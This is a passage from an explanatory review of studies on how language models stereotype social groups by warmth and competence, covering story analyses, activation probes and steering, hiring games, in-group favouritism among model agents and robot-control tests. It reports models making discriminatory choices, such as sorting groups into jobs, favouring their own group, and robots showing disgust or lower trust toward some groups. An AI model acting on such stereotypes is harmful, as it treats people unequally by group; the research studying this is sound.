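lift = share of characters with attribute *b* among those with attribute *a* / share with attribute *b* among all characters

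If 30% of a model's Jewish characters worked in finance but only 6% of all its characters did, the lift would be 5. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Lift compares a model's stories with one another, not with real life, so many of the associations were harmless or true, such as old age with retirement.

Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each one on a five-point scale, and the researchers called it harmful if the median rating was 4 or more. By this standard, every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and around 200 harmless ones. All 23 models gave nonbinary characters jobs in the arts unusually often.

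Larger and more capable models were no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a test made up of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Models that pass such a test may still write stereotyped stories, because a stereotype can appear across many stories without any single one looking prejudiced. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

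The stereotypes also varied with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. The association between rural life and illiteracy, for example, appeared almost only in languages that the models connected with developing countries. A study in English alone would miss many of these associations.

#### Judging the harm

Le Jeune and colleagues then had the same 23 models judge the associations. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at .62, but the models rated stereotypes about income, employment, age, education, religion, immigration status and several other attributes as less harmful than people did. They rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful.

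The differences were small. On the attributes that models significantly underrated, their ratings were .13 to .31 points below the human average on the five-point scale, and across all associations they were about .11 points lower. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each model was overall, the pattern remained and was similar across companies. All the judges lived in the UK and about 90% were White, so a different panel might have produced a different list.

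Even a small gap matters if developers use models to check other models' writing. Education, employment and income were among the attributes with the most harmful associations and among those where models underrated the harm. According to the BIAS map, others tend to exclude or neglect poor and elderly people. *StereoTales* did not measure warmth, competence, emotions or treatment, so it cannot show whether models describe that neglect or rate it as acceptable.

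### A competent but cold stereotype

In the stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, 12 of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and 10 linked high income with being Jewish. Both patterns fit the stereotype of a competent but cold group, which the BIAS map links with envy.

Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead studied this stereotype in *From Myth to Model* (*American Psychologist*, 2026). They asked GPT-4 Turbo for 252 Jewish and non-Jewish American names. The model then inferred each person's job, home, values, good traits and bad traits, and wrote a biography of about 100 words (Tel Aviv University, *What's in a Name?*, 2026). The researchers removed the names and all references to religion. GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and 378 people then rated the characters (The Times of Israel, *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*).

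The raters could not see which characters had started with a Jewish name, so any difference between the two sets had to come from what the model had written. They rated the characters with Jewish names as more intelligent, assertive and efficient than the others, but less friendly and likable. They also rated them as more privileged, dominant and obsessive. Human raters' judgments showed the same pattern as the models'. The Jerusalem Post reports that the findings also held for DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral.

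The prompt may have strengthened the effect. According to the Jerusalem Post, the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to imagine being a novelist who is good at choosing names to match characters' traits. An ordinary request for a biography would give the model less reason to treat a name as a clue to personality.

Occupation may also explain part of the result. In Tel Aviv University's published examples, Zachary Oppenheimer is an ambitious financial analyst, while Curtis Stewart "brings history to life" and is an important source of support to others. Readers would probably judge a financial analyst as colder than a history enthusiast even if neither biography mentioned personality. Giving Jewish characters jobs in finance is itself a stereotype, and *StereoTales* found it without the novelist prompt. Comparing characters with the same job would show whether the model also makes Jewish characters colder.

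Gutman and Gilead then turned the traits into character profiles and asked models which famous fictional characters matched them. The answers included Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Michael Corleone. The researchers also asked three models which social groups people associate with those characters' traits, and all three named Jews. This last result is weaker evidence than the ratings, because the researchers told the models in the prompt that the research was about prejudice, and a model could draw that answer from information about the history of antisemitism even if the stereotype doesn't appear in its own writing.

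The researchers link the competent but cold profile to envy. Their reported results concern personality and social position, so they seem to base this link on the theory.

### Comedy or tragedy

*MIST* comes closer to measuring an emotional reaction. Its Affective Attribution Test adapts a psychological method in which people see a word or picture and then judge something unrelated, because their feelings about the word or picture may affect that judgement. The model receives a word for a group and the name of an ordinary object, such as "obesity" and "chair". It has to think of the group word, describe the object, and then classify its own description as comedy or tragedy based on its first reaction.

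*MIST* put 1,500 such prompts to eight models. It divided the groups into advantaged ones, such as Americans and slim people, and disadvantaged ones, such as Arabs and disabled people. If a model felt worse about disadvantaged groups, it should have chosen tragedy more often for them:

| Model | Tragedy, advantaged groups | Tragedy, disadvantaged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.8% | 4.7% |
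| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.5% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.8% | 38.8% |

Only GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1 show a noticeable gap in the expected direction. *MIST* concludes that all the models were biased because it looks at how often each one chose comedy for advantaged groups and tragedy for disadvantaged groups. For example, it treats Claude's 77.7% rate of comedy for advantaged groups as a sign of favouritism, but Claude's rate for disadvantaged groups was 78.0%, so the high rate reflects a general tendency to choose comedy. The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are identical in every column of the published table, which suggests a copying error.

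Averages over so many groups can hide differences between them. Several models chose tragedy more often for disability, excess weight and mental illness. But the test words for those groups included "depression" and "impairment", which name misfortunes rather than people. A model could link these words with tragedy because of their meaning, without any attitude toward people who have these conditions.

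The labels would be hard to interpret even if the gaps were larger. *MIST* treats comedy as positive, though jokes about a group can express contempt. Tragedy could indicate pity, dislike or just a sad scene, so the test cannot separate the four emotions in the BIAS map.

*MIST* also includes a word association test, in which models assign favourable and unfavourable words to one of two groups. Seven of the eight models significantly favoured advantaged groups on sociability, while their competence scores were mostly close to zero or slightly reversed. These results may reflect more than a bias about warmth. *MIST* counts women as the advantaged group and men as a disadvantaged one, so the familiar stereotype of warm women and capable men would raise the sociability scores and lower the competence scores.

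Psychologists use indirect tests partly because people have little time to censor a quick response. Telling a model to answer quickly does not recreate that condition. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, point out that for language models, "implicit" describes how the researcher asks, not an automatic mental process. In their word association test, models linked Dutch street slang with people from migrant backgrounds, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. The models made a similar link when asked directly, so the indirect test did not uncover a stereotype that direct questions had missed.

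### From traits to treatment

None of these projects follows a stereotype through an emotion to the way people treat a group:

| Source | Stereotype | Emotion toward the group | Treatment of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrow and Lopez | Warmth and competence in ratings, keywords and stories | Not measured | Appears in some stories, but not scored |
| Nicolas and Caliskan | Fourteen kinds of trait | Overall favourability only | Not measured |
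| Le Jeune and colleagues | Associations between characters' attributes | Not measured | Not measured |
| *From Myth to Model* | Warmth, competence and other traits | Envy, apparently inferred from the theory | Not measured |
| *MIST* | Competence, sociability and morality | Comedy or tragedy | Not measured |

Stories could supply the missing measurements, because they show what other characters feel about the protagonist and whether they help, avoid or attack that person. Le Jeune and colleagues have released their stories, and researchers could label them for contempt, pity, help and exclusion, much as *SDARE-Bench* labels conversations. Researchers would have to allow for plot, since a protagonist from any group needs some trouble to overcome. They could do this by comparing groups in the same situation, such as a poor and a rich character who each arrive at a job interview.

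## Experiments on what causes what

A model may rate warm groups as receiving more help for at least three reasons. Its judgement of warmth may influence its answer about help, as the BIAS map proposes for people. A group's record of being helped or excluded may instead influence how warm or competent the model rates it. Or the model may have learned both from its training text, without using either to work out the other. If writers often call nurses kind and often describe people helping nurses, a model can repeat each fact separately and the ratings will still correlate.

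Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Researchers have changed the numbers inside a model, the wording of a prompt and the results of a model's own decisions. They have found some influence in both directions, but no published experiment appears to have traced the whole path from a stereotype of a group, through an emotion, to how a model treats that group.

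### Finding warmth and competence inside a model

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, a head might carry information from the word "nurses" to a later point in the sentence where the model uses it.

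Researchers look for a concept in the activations with a probe, a simple formula that predicts a score from them:

predicted warmth = *w*₁ × *h*₁ + *w*₂ × *h*₂ + … + *b*

Here each *h* is an activation, and the researcher chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the predictions fit known scores.

In *SCoUT*, Wu and colleagues fitted such a probe to every attention head. They gave the model a short neutral prompt naming one of the 98 groups, averaged each head's output, and used the probe to predict the warmth and competence scores they had calculated from the model's forced choices. For the best head, the rank correlation between predictions and scores was .83 for warmth and .90 for competence. The top 1% of heads averaged .73 for warmth and .79 for competence.

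These figures are probably too high. Llama 3.3-70B has 5,120 heads, so the best one will fit well partly by chance. Each head also outputs 128 numbers, more than the number of groups, so a flexible enough probe could fit even random scores. Wu and colleagues limited this problem by penalising large weights, but they do not report testing the probes on groups left out of the fitting.

A test with ordinary words is more convincing. Wu and colleagues put words that people had rated for warmth or competence into sentences such as "The person is known as friendly by others", then applied the probes they had fitted on social groups. Warm words scored .081 higher than cold ones, close to the gap of .087 between the warmest and coldest groups. For competence, the gap was only .038 for words, compared with .125 for groups. The competence heads may therefore track groups' status more than competence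 itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that writers often mention a group's status and its abilities together.

### Steering warmth, competence and emotion

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the information affects the output, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *w*

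Suppose a head had only two activations, (2, 1), with weights (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0. The predicted warmth would be 2. Steering with *α* = 5 would change the activations to (5, 5) and the predicted warmth to 7. A negative *α* would lower the predicted warmth.

Wu and colleagues steered the warmth heads while the model wrote reviews of professors of different races and genders. A separate program scored how communal the language was, meaning how much it presented the professor as caring and supportive. The average score was 57.5 without steering, 40.4 with *α* = −30 and 86.7 with *α* = +30. Steering toward warmth raised the score for all eight combinations of race and gender, and steering away from it lowered the score for all but Hispanic men, whose score rose by 7.7 points.

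They tested competence only with examples. An intern giving a research talk was hesitant when they steered the model one way and confident when they steered it the other way.

These results show that changing the activations changes how warm or competent a character seems, but not that it changes how others treat the character. In one example, steering toward warmth made a fictional CEO offer help to a stranger, whereas the BIAS map predicts that a group seen as warm will receive help from others. Wu and colleagues did not measure emotions or behaviour toward a group after steering, and their ratings of pity, envy, admiration and contempt came from the unaltered model.

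The steering also made the reviews warmer for every kind of professor, so it may have changed the model's general tone rather than its judgement of particular professors. *SCoUT* reports no comparison with a random change of the same size, which would help rule out side effects. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes that comparison for models that interpret images. Steering in random directions had almost no effect, while steering in emotion directions changed the emotion the model named for 47% of the faces and the gender it named for only 2%.

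Steering one trait can also change another. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that the directions for warmth and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) overlap. Steering away from sycophancy made replies less warm, even after the researchers removed the overlap.

The closest evidence that a model's judgement of competence affects how it treats people comes from a hiring experiment. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences a beginner might write. They then steered three small models along the resulting "expertise" direction as the models decided whether to hire each of 111 applicants for an IT job.

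| Model | Hired, steered toward beginner | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Cuddy and colleagues count a failure to hire as passive harm, which the BIAS map links to low competence, so the effect goes the way the theory predicts. But an applicant's expertise is a legitimate reason to hire them and differs from a stereotype about their group. The applicants that Llama 3 rejected without steering also often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Steering along a direction can evidently change a decision even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

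Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether emotion affects behaviour, though not behaviour toward social groups. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. They added an emotion pattern to the model's activations only at the words describing certain activities. The "blissful" pattern raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of 303 points means that a model previously indifferent between two activities would choose the one with the "hostile" pattern about 15% of the time.

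The same method could work for groups. Researchers could add a contempt pattern only where a group's name appears, so that the tone of the whole conversation doesn't change, and then ask the model to divide money. This would test whether contempt leads to worse treatment of the group.

### Impressions of the person writing

Chatbot users rarely state which groups they belong to, but their writing gives clues. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied whether a model's activations reflect how warm and competent a user seems. They use "impressions" as an analogy and do not suggest that models perceive people.

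Three small models nearly always gave a flattering answer when a simulated user asked "What is your impression of me?", and their answers matched the intended traits little more often than chance. They did better when asked about the author of a text, judging warmth correctly up to 81% of the time and competence up to 65%.

Deas and McKeown therefore used probes. They had each model write roughly 275,000 messages in the voice of users with given traits, such as "caring" and "unintelligent", and fitted probes to the resulting activations. The best probes identified the intended warmth 80 to 90% of the time and the intended competence 75 to 85%. Four people who compared pairs of the messages mostly agreed with the intended traits, so the models' portrayal of how a warm or incompetent person writes is recognisable to people too. The portrayal may still be a caricature, since the probes were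 trained on messages from invented users.

The messages written for warm users contained more polite, tentative phrases, such as "I was wondering if you could". Those for cold users contained more negations and more uses of "you". Messages for incompetent users were more casual, with internet slang and words such as "gonna".

Dialect also affected the probes' scores. Deas and McKeown compared texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, with versions of the same texts in the English typical of White Americans. The probes scored the African American Language versions much lower on competence and slightly lower on warmth. Because the paired texts had the same content, this is good evidence that dialect itself changes the model's internal state.

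The evidence linking that state to the reply is weaker because it is only correlational. Deas and McKeown applied the probes to 2,000 real opening messages and had a larger model rate the replies from 1 to 9. Users who scored as warm and competent tended to get better replies. With message and reply length held constant, the odds of a better rating were 1.4 to 2.5 times as high at the highest possible competence score as at the lowest, depending on the model, and 1.6 to 2.9 times as high for warmth. Replies to users at the top of the competence scale also contained 50 to 69% fewer hedging words than replies to users at the bottom, but warmth had no consistent relation to hedging.

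A clear, polite question may be easier to answer well, whatever the model represents about its author. Testing this requires keeping the message the same while steering the model's representation of the author, which Deas and McKeown did not do. Fuentes and Mueller did this for expertise, and models answered the same career questions in more complex language when steered toward "expert" and in simpler language when steered toward "beginner". A model's representation of a user's competence can therefore affect how it writes to them, although adapting an explanation to a beginner may be helpful.

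The result on hedging is harder to interpret. *It's How You Ask* (2026) steered a model toward the activations produced by a prompt style that it associates with women, and the replies contained more hedging. That style contains many hedges, so the model may have been copying it rather than reacting to the user's supposed lack of confidence.

### When treatment comes before the stereotype

People may also form stereotypes from the positions they see groups in. If nearly all the doctors in a town come from one group, residents may conclude that its members are clever and caring, even if the doctors got their jobs by chance. This is compatible with the stereotype content model, since Fiske and colleagues expect people to infer competence from status. But it reverses the order in the BIAS map, where beliefs about a group shape how people treat it.

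Bai, Griffiths and Fiske tested this on people with a hiring game. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *SCoUT*, then gave the game to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The player advises the mayor of an invented city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens, one applicant from each group applies, and the player picks one and learns whether the hire succeeded. The 20 jobs fall into four types, based on whether people see the workers as warm and whether they see them as competent. For example, people see doctors as both and janitors as neither. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

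A player who picks a Tufa as the first doctor will therefore probably succeed, and may then keep picking Tufas for similar jobs. Those hires will mostly succeed too, so the player never learns that a Weki would have done equally well. Repeating the choice does not hurt the player's results, but it excludes the other groups from those jobs.

Wu, Liu and colleagues measured this sorting with an index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

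sorting index = 2 − average over groups of [−Σ *p* × log₂(*p*)]

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to each type of job. The index is 2 if each group works in only one type, 1 if each splits its hires equally between two types, and 0 if each is spread evenly over all four. Random hiring scored .25 rather than 0 because a group gets only about ten hires, which rarely divide evenly.

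The 200 human players averaged .84, while the most advanced models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models usually do better on BBQ, the test of stereotyped answers, but they sorted the groups more than older and smaller models did. The results were similar when models placed refugees in cities or conscripts in army units.

The groups that ended up in each type of job mostly differed from one run to the next, as expected if the assignments depended on early results and not on the names. To check this, Wu, Liu and colleagues also gave the models 400 separate single vacancies. They found index values between .03 and .23, which they compared with the .25 for random hiring. That comparison is too lenient, because chance produces much less unevenness in 400 hires than in 40. If the hires were divided equally among the groups, chance would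 give an index of only about .02. Claude Sonnet 4, answering without reasoning first, had the highest value (.23) and the most consistent assignments between runs, so the names or their order may have influenced its choices from the start.

With real racial groups and jobs that people associate with them, sorting was about as strong, but the assignments hardly varied between runs. The measure of variation fell from .56 to .14 for GPT-4o without reasoning. In this version of the experiment, the model's associations seem to have come from training.

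After the original game, people rated the groups they had hired as doctors as warmer and more competent than those they had hired as janitors, so the treatment had produced the stereotype. Wu, Liu and colleagues showed that models create unequal treatment from chance results, but they did not test whether a stereotype follows, because they did not ask the models for ratings of warmth, competence or emotion.

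The researchers did ask a related question, which group was best for a given job, in a version where the groups really differed. Success rates in that version ranged from 75 to 90% depending on the job. After 40 rounds, two models named the best group only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds did not improve their accuracy.

#### What reduced the sorting

| Change | Effect on sorting |
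|---|---|
| Reasoning before each answer | Small reductions, often not statistically significant |
| More randomness in the model's choice of words | No significant change in three of four models |
| Success rate of 10% instead of 90% | Large reductions in some models, but only two results were below the random level |
| Realistic success rates for each job (tested on GPT-4o) | Index of .60 to .82, well above random hiring |
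| Applicants' age and education added | Average reduction of .70 in the refugee version |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape added | Average reduction of .42 in the refugee version |
| Appeals to fairness, equality or the city's values | Some reductions, but inconsistent |
| A bonus for variety in hiring | Below the random level in almost every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The bonus was 1 point the first time the model hired from a group for a type of job, half a point the second time, a third of a point the third time, and so on. It worked because it rewarded the model for trying other groups, whereas in the original game the model could score just as well without trying them. But when groups differ in their suitability for jobs, the bonus lowers the number of successful hires. An employer would have to know whether the groups differ in this way before using it.

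Information about individuals reduced sorting by group the most when it was relevant to the decision. This suggests that models sort by group partly because the game gives them no other information about the applicants.

#### Copying how groups treat each other

More recent models also pick up unequal treatment by observing it. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) assigned copies of a model to groups with arbitrary names and gave the copies ten rounds of made-up history. Each copy then divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. The table shows the points each copy gave the member of its own group minus the points it gave the member of the other group.

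| Model | Groups had favoured their own | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

The columns differed only in the history, so past treatment caused the later treatment. Chen concludes that the models were conforming to what they had observed. They may not have needed any belief about what each group's members are like. In a related test, most models also favoured strangers who carried their own group's name.

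Chen's other tests come closer to showing that how a copy is treated changes its attitudes. When two members of a copy's own group took points from it and the rest went along, the copy turned against the group in its warmth ratings. On 12 of 15 OpenAI models, it also gave far fewer points to members who had not been involved. But the copy's attitudes and its treatment of others did not always change together. When one member cheated, the copy's pride in the group fell on all 15 models, while the number of points it gave other members changed by less than one on 14 of them.

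### The missing experiment

A full test of the BIAS map would vary an invented group's warmth and competence separately, measure the emotions the model names, and then have it make real allocations. The closest existing study is *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025). It divided 25 simulated townspeople, all run by a language model, into two arbitrary groups and varied whether each side felt threatened physically or in its values. Physical threat raised the number of hostile actions more than threats to values did. But the prompts told the characters that they "strongly feel" threatened, which supplies the emotion instead of letting it follow from a belief about the group. The study also did not vary competence or measure pity and envy.

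The missing experiment could describe each group through what its members do. Returning lost wallets suggests warmth, for example, and repairing complex machinery suggests competence. Words such as "friendly" would make it too easy for the model to complete a familiar phrase about helping friendly people. Researchers should use separate conversations to check that each description changes only the intended judgement. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), making a chatbot more competent also raised people's ratings of its warmth by 1.1 points, compared with 1.75 points for a same-sized step in warmth itself.

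The model would then make one of four decisions, each in a new conversation:

| Behaviour | Decision | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Active facilitation | Give up points so that the group gains | More for warm groups |
| Active harm | Give up points so that the group loses | More for cold groups |
| Passive facilitation | Choose a member as a partner | More for competent groups |
| Passive harm | Leave the group out of a shared activity | More for incompetent groups |

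Decisions should require the model to give something up where possible. In Chen's study, group names alone produced a typical gap of about 6 points when the model lost nothing by giving, but only about 2 when it could keep the points. The partner's ability should not affect the score, because otherwise choosing a competent partner would simply be a good strategy.

Researchers would collect ratings of admiration, pity, envy and contempt in separate conversations. To test whether stereotypes affect behaviour through these emotions, they would steer the model along each emotion's direction, only at the group's name, and compare the results with steering along random directions. They would also remove the emotion's direction from the activations. If a group seen as warm but incompetent still received help after they removed pity, pity would not be necessary for that result.

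Researchers would need roughly 22 descriptions for each combination of warmth and competence, or 88 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which is about the smallest that Cuddy and colleagues found in people. Running each description more times would not reduce the number needed.

A second version would reverse the order. The model would read that people had helped, attacked, hired or excluded a group, without reading anything about its members' character, and then rate the group's warmth and competence. An easy first step would be to add those ratings to the end of the hiring game.

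Neither version should mention psychology, because naming an experiment can change how a model answers. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated a famous experiment in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. The open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented an ordinary task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Bose also found that the model refused more often in some conditions than in others when asked to divide points between groups, so uneven refusals could distort these results too.

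## Whether the associations lead to unequal treatment

Suppose that a model associates disabled people with low competence, and an employer uses it to screen job applications. The stereotype will cost disabled applicants a job only if four things are true:

1. The model associates the group with low warmth or low competence.
2. The association is active when the model carries out a task, and not only when it describes what society thinks.
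3. The association changes the model's decision.
4. The decision reaches the applicant before anyone corrects it.

If each step held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, the harm would follow in only about 41% of cases. A group can also fare worse without any of these steps. Wu and colleagues showed that models in the hiring game sort invented groups into different jobs even when the models start with no stereotypes about those groups.

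Models almost certainly make such associations. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* asked six models from 2026 for their "default impression" of people from each of 34 Chinese regions, without mentioning society's views. In every model, the highest- and lowest-rated regions for capability differed by at least 1.7 points on a five-point scale. It is harder to show that these associations affect what a model does, and that anyone suffers as a result.

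### Associations and decisions in one study

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three standard tests and found almost no bias. When BBQ's questions lacked the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it could not tell. Its texts about different groups were similar in tone, and it treated people much the same in 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions.

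They then gave eight models, including GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, two less obvious tests. These covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The word association test gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group names after each. The score is:

bias = (share of group A's words that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of group B's words that fit the stereotype of B) − 1

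The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = .43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1.

The relative decision test checks whether the same associations affect how a model chooses between people. The model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each of them one of two roles. An unbiased model would make the stereotyped assignment half the time. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one, and to have Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings.

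The association and decision tests each found significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the two exceptions differed. The models showed no significant association bias against Asian or Hispanic names, yet their decisions disadvantaged people with those names. For Buddhism and body weight, the models had biased associations but made no significantly biased decisions. A model's associations therefore predict its decisions only imperfectly.

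Bai and colleagues measured the link directly by having GPT-4 do the word association and decision tasks in a single prompt. The odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high at a word association score of 1 as at a score of 0. If GPT-4 made the stereotyped choice half the time at a score of 0, it would make it 73% of the time at a score of 1.

The shared prompt probably inflates this figure, because GPT-4 made its decisions just after writing down its associations. The decision tasks also closely resembled the word lists. In one, the model chooses which of two preschoolers should draw the word "painful" and which "joyful". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may make the test less realistic. They also scored the associations with OpenAI's embedding models, whose results never appeared in GPT-4's prompt. Those scores predicted the decisions too, but less well.

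The 21 stereotypes only partly match warmth and competence. The word lists on science, careers and power are close to competence, and those on guilt and weapons suggest bad intentions. Others contrast pleasant words with unpleasant ones, which measures general valence. The study also did not measure emotions toward the groups. It is therefore better evidence that some kind of association is related to decisions than that the BIAS map correctly describes the relationship.

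How an employer asks the question may matter as much as the stereotype. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, it agreed to 97% of favourable assignments for marginalised groups and 93% for other groups. Bai and colleagues conclude that models are less biased when they do not have to compare people. That is true of favourable assignments, but GPT-4 agreed to 85% of unfavourable assignments for marginalised groups and only 59% for other groups. When asked whether female students should study a subject, GPT-4 said yes 91% of the time for science and 100% for the humanities.

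These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) ran similar tests on more than 50 models and found that newer or larger ones were not necessarily less biased, and that some scored worse than their predecessors.

### What refusals prevent

The models Bai and colleagues tested refused to choose between two groups in about 20% of the decisions, so they could not choose the wrong group in those cases. They did not refuse any of the word lists.

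In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools. When asked which of two groups should receive authority or resources, the models refused 16% of the time on average. When they answered, they made the stereotyped choice 98% of the time.

These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that models counter stereotypes when the purpose of a question is obvious. That description fits some models on a different task, judging which of two scenarios was more plausible. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the stereotyped answer to only 16% of those questions, compared with an average of 54% across models.

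Models also refused to complete insulting sentences more often than flattering ones. Kumar and colleagues asked models to complete both kinds of sentence with the name of a group. For race, the models refused 13.6% of the insulting sentences and 3.4% of the flattering ones. For caste, they refused 8.7% and 1.0%. A model might therefore decline to call Chamars, a caste low in the traditional Hindu hierarchy, "polluted", but agree that Brahmins, at the top of it, are "pure".

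Part of this test measures knowledge of society. One sentence describes a person who "was considered pure and sacred", and completing it with "Brahmin" accurately reports whom people considered pure, without necessarily endorsing that prejudice. The lopsided refusals still matter for decisions, because two candidates often compete for one place. A model that never insults the Chamar applicant but always praises the Brahmin passes over the Chamar applicant, which the BIAS map would class as passive harm.

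### Robots that react to a person's group

When a language model controls a robot, it has to choose an expression or an action toward a particular person, which brings stereotypes closer to behaviour. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025) tested two models on such choices. Each prompt described a robot's task, named the person's group and listed the options. The researchers then calculated the probability the model assigned to each option. A robot that worked this way would take the most probable one.

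| Task | text-davinci-003 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a facial expression | Pity for blind people and people described as "mute", sadness for paralysed people and amputees | Disgust for Christians, Iraqis, Jews and Muslims, fear for Arabs, pity for disabled people |
| Decide how far to trust a co-worker | Low trust for blind, paralysed and "mute" people | Low trust for Black people and many nationalities, though by a small margin |
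| Judge security risk | Almost never high | High for Palestinians, Muslims and Middle Eastern people |
| Set a rescue priority | Low for White people, able-bodied people and atheists | Low for White people, able-bodied people and Americans, but also for Indians and Kenyans |

Text-davinci-003 offered disabled people more help but left them out of shared tasks, which is close to what the BIAS map predicts for pitied groups. When the robot could help one of two hotel guests with their luggage, the model put on average 97 percentage points more probability on the disabled guest. When the robot needed someone to help cook dinner, the model put 67 points more on the nondisabled person, and for laundry the gap was 66 points.

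Some of this is sensible, since a wheelchair user may well want help with luggage. But a deaf person can cook, and the model preferred to ask a nondisabled person almost regardless of the disability. Azeem and colleagues add that many disabled people consider a display of pity harmful in itself.

Mistral 7B did not show the same pattern. On average, its answers favoured asking disabled people to do the chores. They also tended to favour asking other age groups, including children and elderly people, before an "adult" to carry a heavy box, which no familiar stereotype explains. The disgust in its answers about Christians is also odd, because text-davinci-003 placed Christians among the warm groups in Jeoung and colleagues' study. Some of this weak model's harmful answers may be accidents of wording. Wording affected even text-davinci-003, which predicted that a "Gypsy" person's office would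 be dirty but did not predict this for a "Romani" person, although both names refer to the same people.

King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), a press release about the study, presents the disgust in Mistral's outputs as a finding about popular models. The discrimination tests used only these two models, and both were old by then. The tests are useful mainly because they measured an emotion and several kinds of treatment for the same groups. Jeoung and colleagues had already collected text-davinci-003's ratings of warmth and competence for some of those groups, including Muslims and Black people. Comparing the two sets of results would show whether the model left out the same groups it rated as incompetent.

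### Identical candidates

After collecting ratings from each model, the regional study had it choose between two candidates who were identical except for their home region. The nine tasks included university admission, jobs, romance and cooperation. Each pair of regions appeared in both orders, for a total of 10,098 choices per model.

The models strongly favoured some regions over others. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every comparison.

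The paper's main results do not include the correlation between a region's ratings and its success in these choices, but they are enough to calculate a minimum for competence. For GPT-5.4, a region's economic output (GDP) correlated at .85 with its competence rating and at .89 with its success in the job tasks. By the formula used earlier to check GPT-3.5's contempt ratings, competence and success must therefore correlate at .52 or higher across the 31 mainland regions. For the other five models, the minimum is between .11 and .33. All six models therefore tended to choose people from regions they rated as more competent.

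The BIAS map would predict this, since it links competence with cooperation and association, but the stereotype may not be the cause. A model could associate rich regions with successful people, and draw on that both when it rates competence and when it picks a candidate.

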